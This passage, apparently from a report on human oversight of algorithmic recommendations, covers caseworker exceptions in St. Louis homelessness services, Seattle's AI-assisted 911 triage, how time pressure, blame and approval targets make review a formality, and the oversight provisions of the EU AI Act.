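| Gain when an exception helps | 20 weeks | 5 weeks (80% of the time) or 80 weeks (20%) |
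| Threshold on the first day | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Gains worth an exception on the first day | Any | Only 80 weeks |
| Chance of using the exception on the first day | 50% | 10% |

The average gain is the same in both situations, but the second caseworker should usually wait. If every gain doubled, the threshold would double too, and the caseworker would make exceptions just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of distributions that how often exceptions are worthwhile depends on how the gains are spread, not on how large they are. Their model assumes that the caseworker can see each gain exactly, which is impossible in practice.

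The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers had no algorithmic recommendations when they placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Pokharel and colleagues later trained a short decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict the usual placement, and counted every placement that differed from its prediction as an exception. Some of these exceptions may therefore be prediction errors.

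Exceptions shifted towards whichever service had openings. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter instead were 19% lower after a week with 4.4 more departures from transitional housing, and 16% higher after a week with 5.7 more departures from shelters. Each increase is one standard deviation. The odds of any exception were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model predicts early exceptions when gains are fairly similar, but households that wait over a weekend may have different needs.

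The records don't show whether the exceptions helped, and the caseworkers had no AI to trust or distrust. But the records do suggest that agencies tracking overrides could misread a fall in them. If staff make fewer exceptions when beds are full, overrides may fall because there are fewer beds to offer, even if nobody's trust in the system has changed.

### Emergency dispatch

Emergency dispatchers have worked with software recommendations for years. Seattle's dispatch software, for example, recommends which type of unit to send based on the caller's problem and location (Garcia, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). Newer AI tools can also transcribe calls, translate them or suggest where to send a caller.

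In December 2026, 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals reported in Carey's *Survey* (2026). That figure combines centres that use AI every day with others that are only considering it. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, but this stated preference doesn't show whether dispatchers would trust a recommendation about who gets an ambulance. Centres may also adopt AI out of necessity, since many are short-staffed (Iowa Public Radio, *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers*, 2026).

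Since December 2023, Seattle's fire department has used software from the Danish company Corti that listens to 911 medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. Beekman (2026) reported in June, in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, that the department had used the software for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review.

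| What happened in Seattle | What it suggests about trust or reliance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% | The prompts may have changed dispatchers' decisions | Whether the prompts caused the rise, and whether the extra transfers were right |
| Dispatchers still transferred callers at different rates | Some may follow the prompts more than others | Which dispatchers made better decisions |
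| The department doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore prompts | Dispatchers are formally free to disagree | How often they do, and whether they feel free |
| Callers didn't know about the AI | Nothing, because they had no chance to trust or distrust it | Whether they would accept it if they knew |

It is also hard to learn whether the prompts deserve trust. In May 2026 the department had no figures on whether the AI improved results for callers. The city doesn't track how long people wait for ambulances that the nurse line orders, so a dispatcher may never hear that a transfer went wrong. In 2022 a caller named Pamela Hogan waited more than 10 hours after a transfer and was later found dead. Her case predates the AI prompts, but it shows how serious a wrong transfer could be.

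A 2019 memo warned that callers' accents, disabilities or race could bias such AI. The department didn't address the warning before it started using the prompts, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have called for it to suspend them until there is a public evaluation. The fire chief told the city council that the decision "still rests with the dispatcher". Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that officials also said the University of Washington is evaluating the program. That evaluation will be much more informative if it tracks what happened to callers after dispatchers accepted or ignored a prompt.

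### How approval becomes a formality

A dispatcher or coordinator can formally have the final say and still approve almost every plan. The simplest reason is lack of time. If a coordinator has 60 plans to approve in an eight-hour shift, and checking a headcount by phone takes 15 minutes, checking one headcount per plan would take 15 hours. Even an explanation that identifies the most doubtful number in each plan won't help much if the coordinator doesn't have time to make the calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase overreliance.

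Blame can have the same effect. Let p be the chance, in the coordinator's view, that a plan is flawed. Let F be the blame for approving a flawed plan and O the blame for overruling a sound one. A coordinator who wants to avoid blame will overrule the plan only if

p > O ÷ (O + F).

If the coordinator would be blamed equally for approving a flawed plan and for overruling a sound one, they overrule any plan that seems more likely than not to be flawed. If overruling a sound plan brings four times as much blame, they have to be more than 80% sure that the plan is flawed. An explanation could then raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 70%, a large and perhaps justified loss of trust, without changing their decision to sign the plan.

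The pressure can also push the coordinator towards rejecting plans. If approving a flawed plan brings four times as much blame as rejecting a sound one, the coordinator will reject any plan with more than a 20% chance of being flawed, including many sound ones. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow automated advice uncritically when they were held accountable. Accountability can therefore be useful, depending on whether people have to answer for the quality of their decisions or only for departing from the recommendation.

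Staff don't always accept recommendations automatically, even when rejecting them takes an extra step. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation labelled mandatory, yet they still didn't investigate about a third of the reports with that label.

Targets can be more damaging because they may prevent people from using good judgement. If 80 of 100 plans are sound, a coordinator who could identify every flawed plan would approve 80. To meet a 90% approval target, the coordinator would have to approve at least 10 flawed plans. An agency might set such a target because approvals are easier to count than good decisions.

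In Seattle, a Corti news release quoted the fire department's medical director crediting the AI with a 50% rise in transfers, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. More transfers are a success only if the callers didn't need an ambulance. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit, warned that human review could weaken if dispatchers had an incentive to agree with the AI. Beekman found no evidence of such an incentive in Seattle, but a department that celebrates the number of transfers could unintentionally create one.

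### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the risk of overreliance, and disregard or override the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, so an agency could give a coordinator full authority to overrule plans but too little time to check them.

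If an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these rules would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency dispatch. An agency should therefore check the current timetable before assuming that a supplier already has to meet the requirements.
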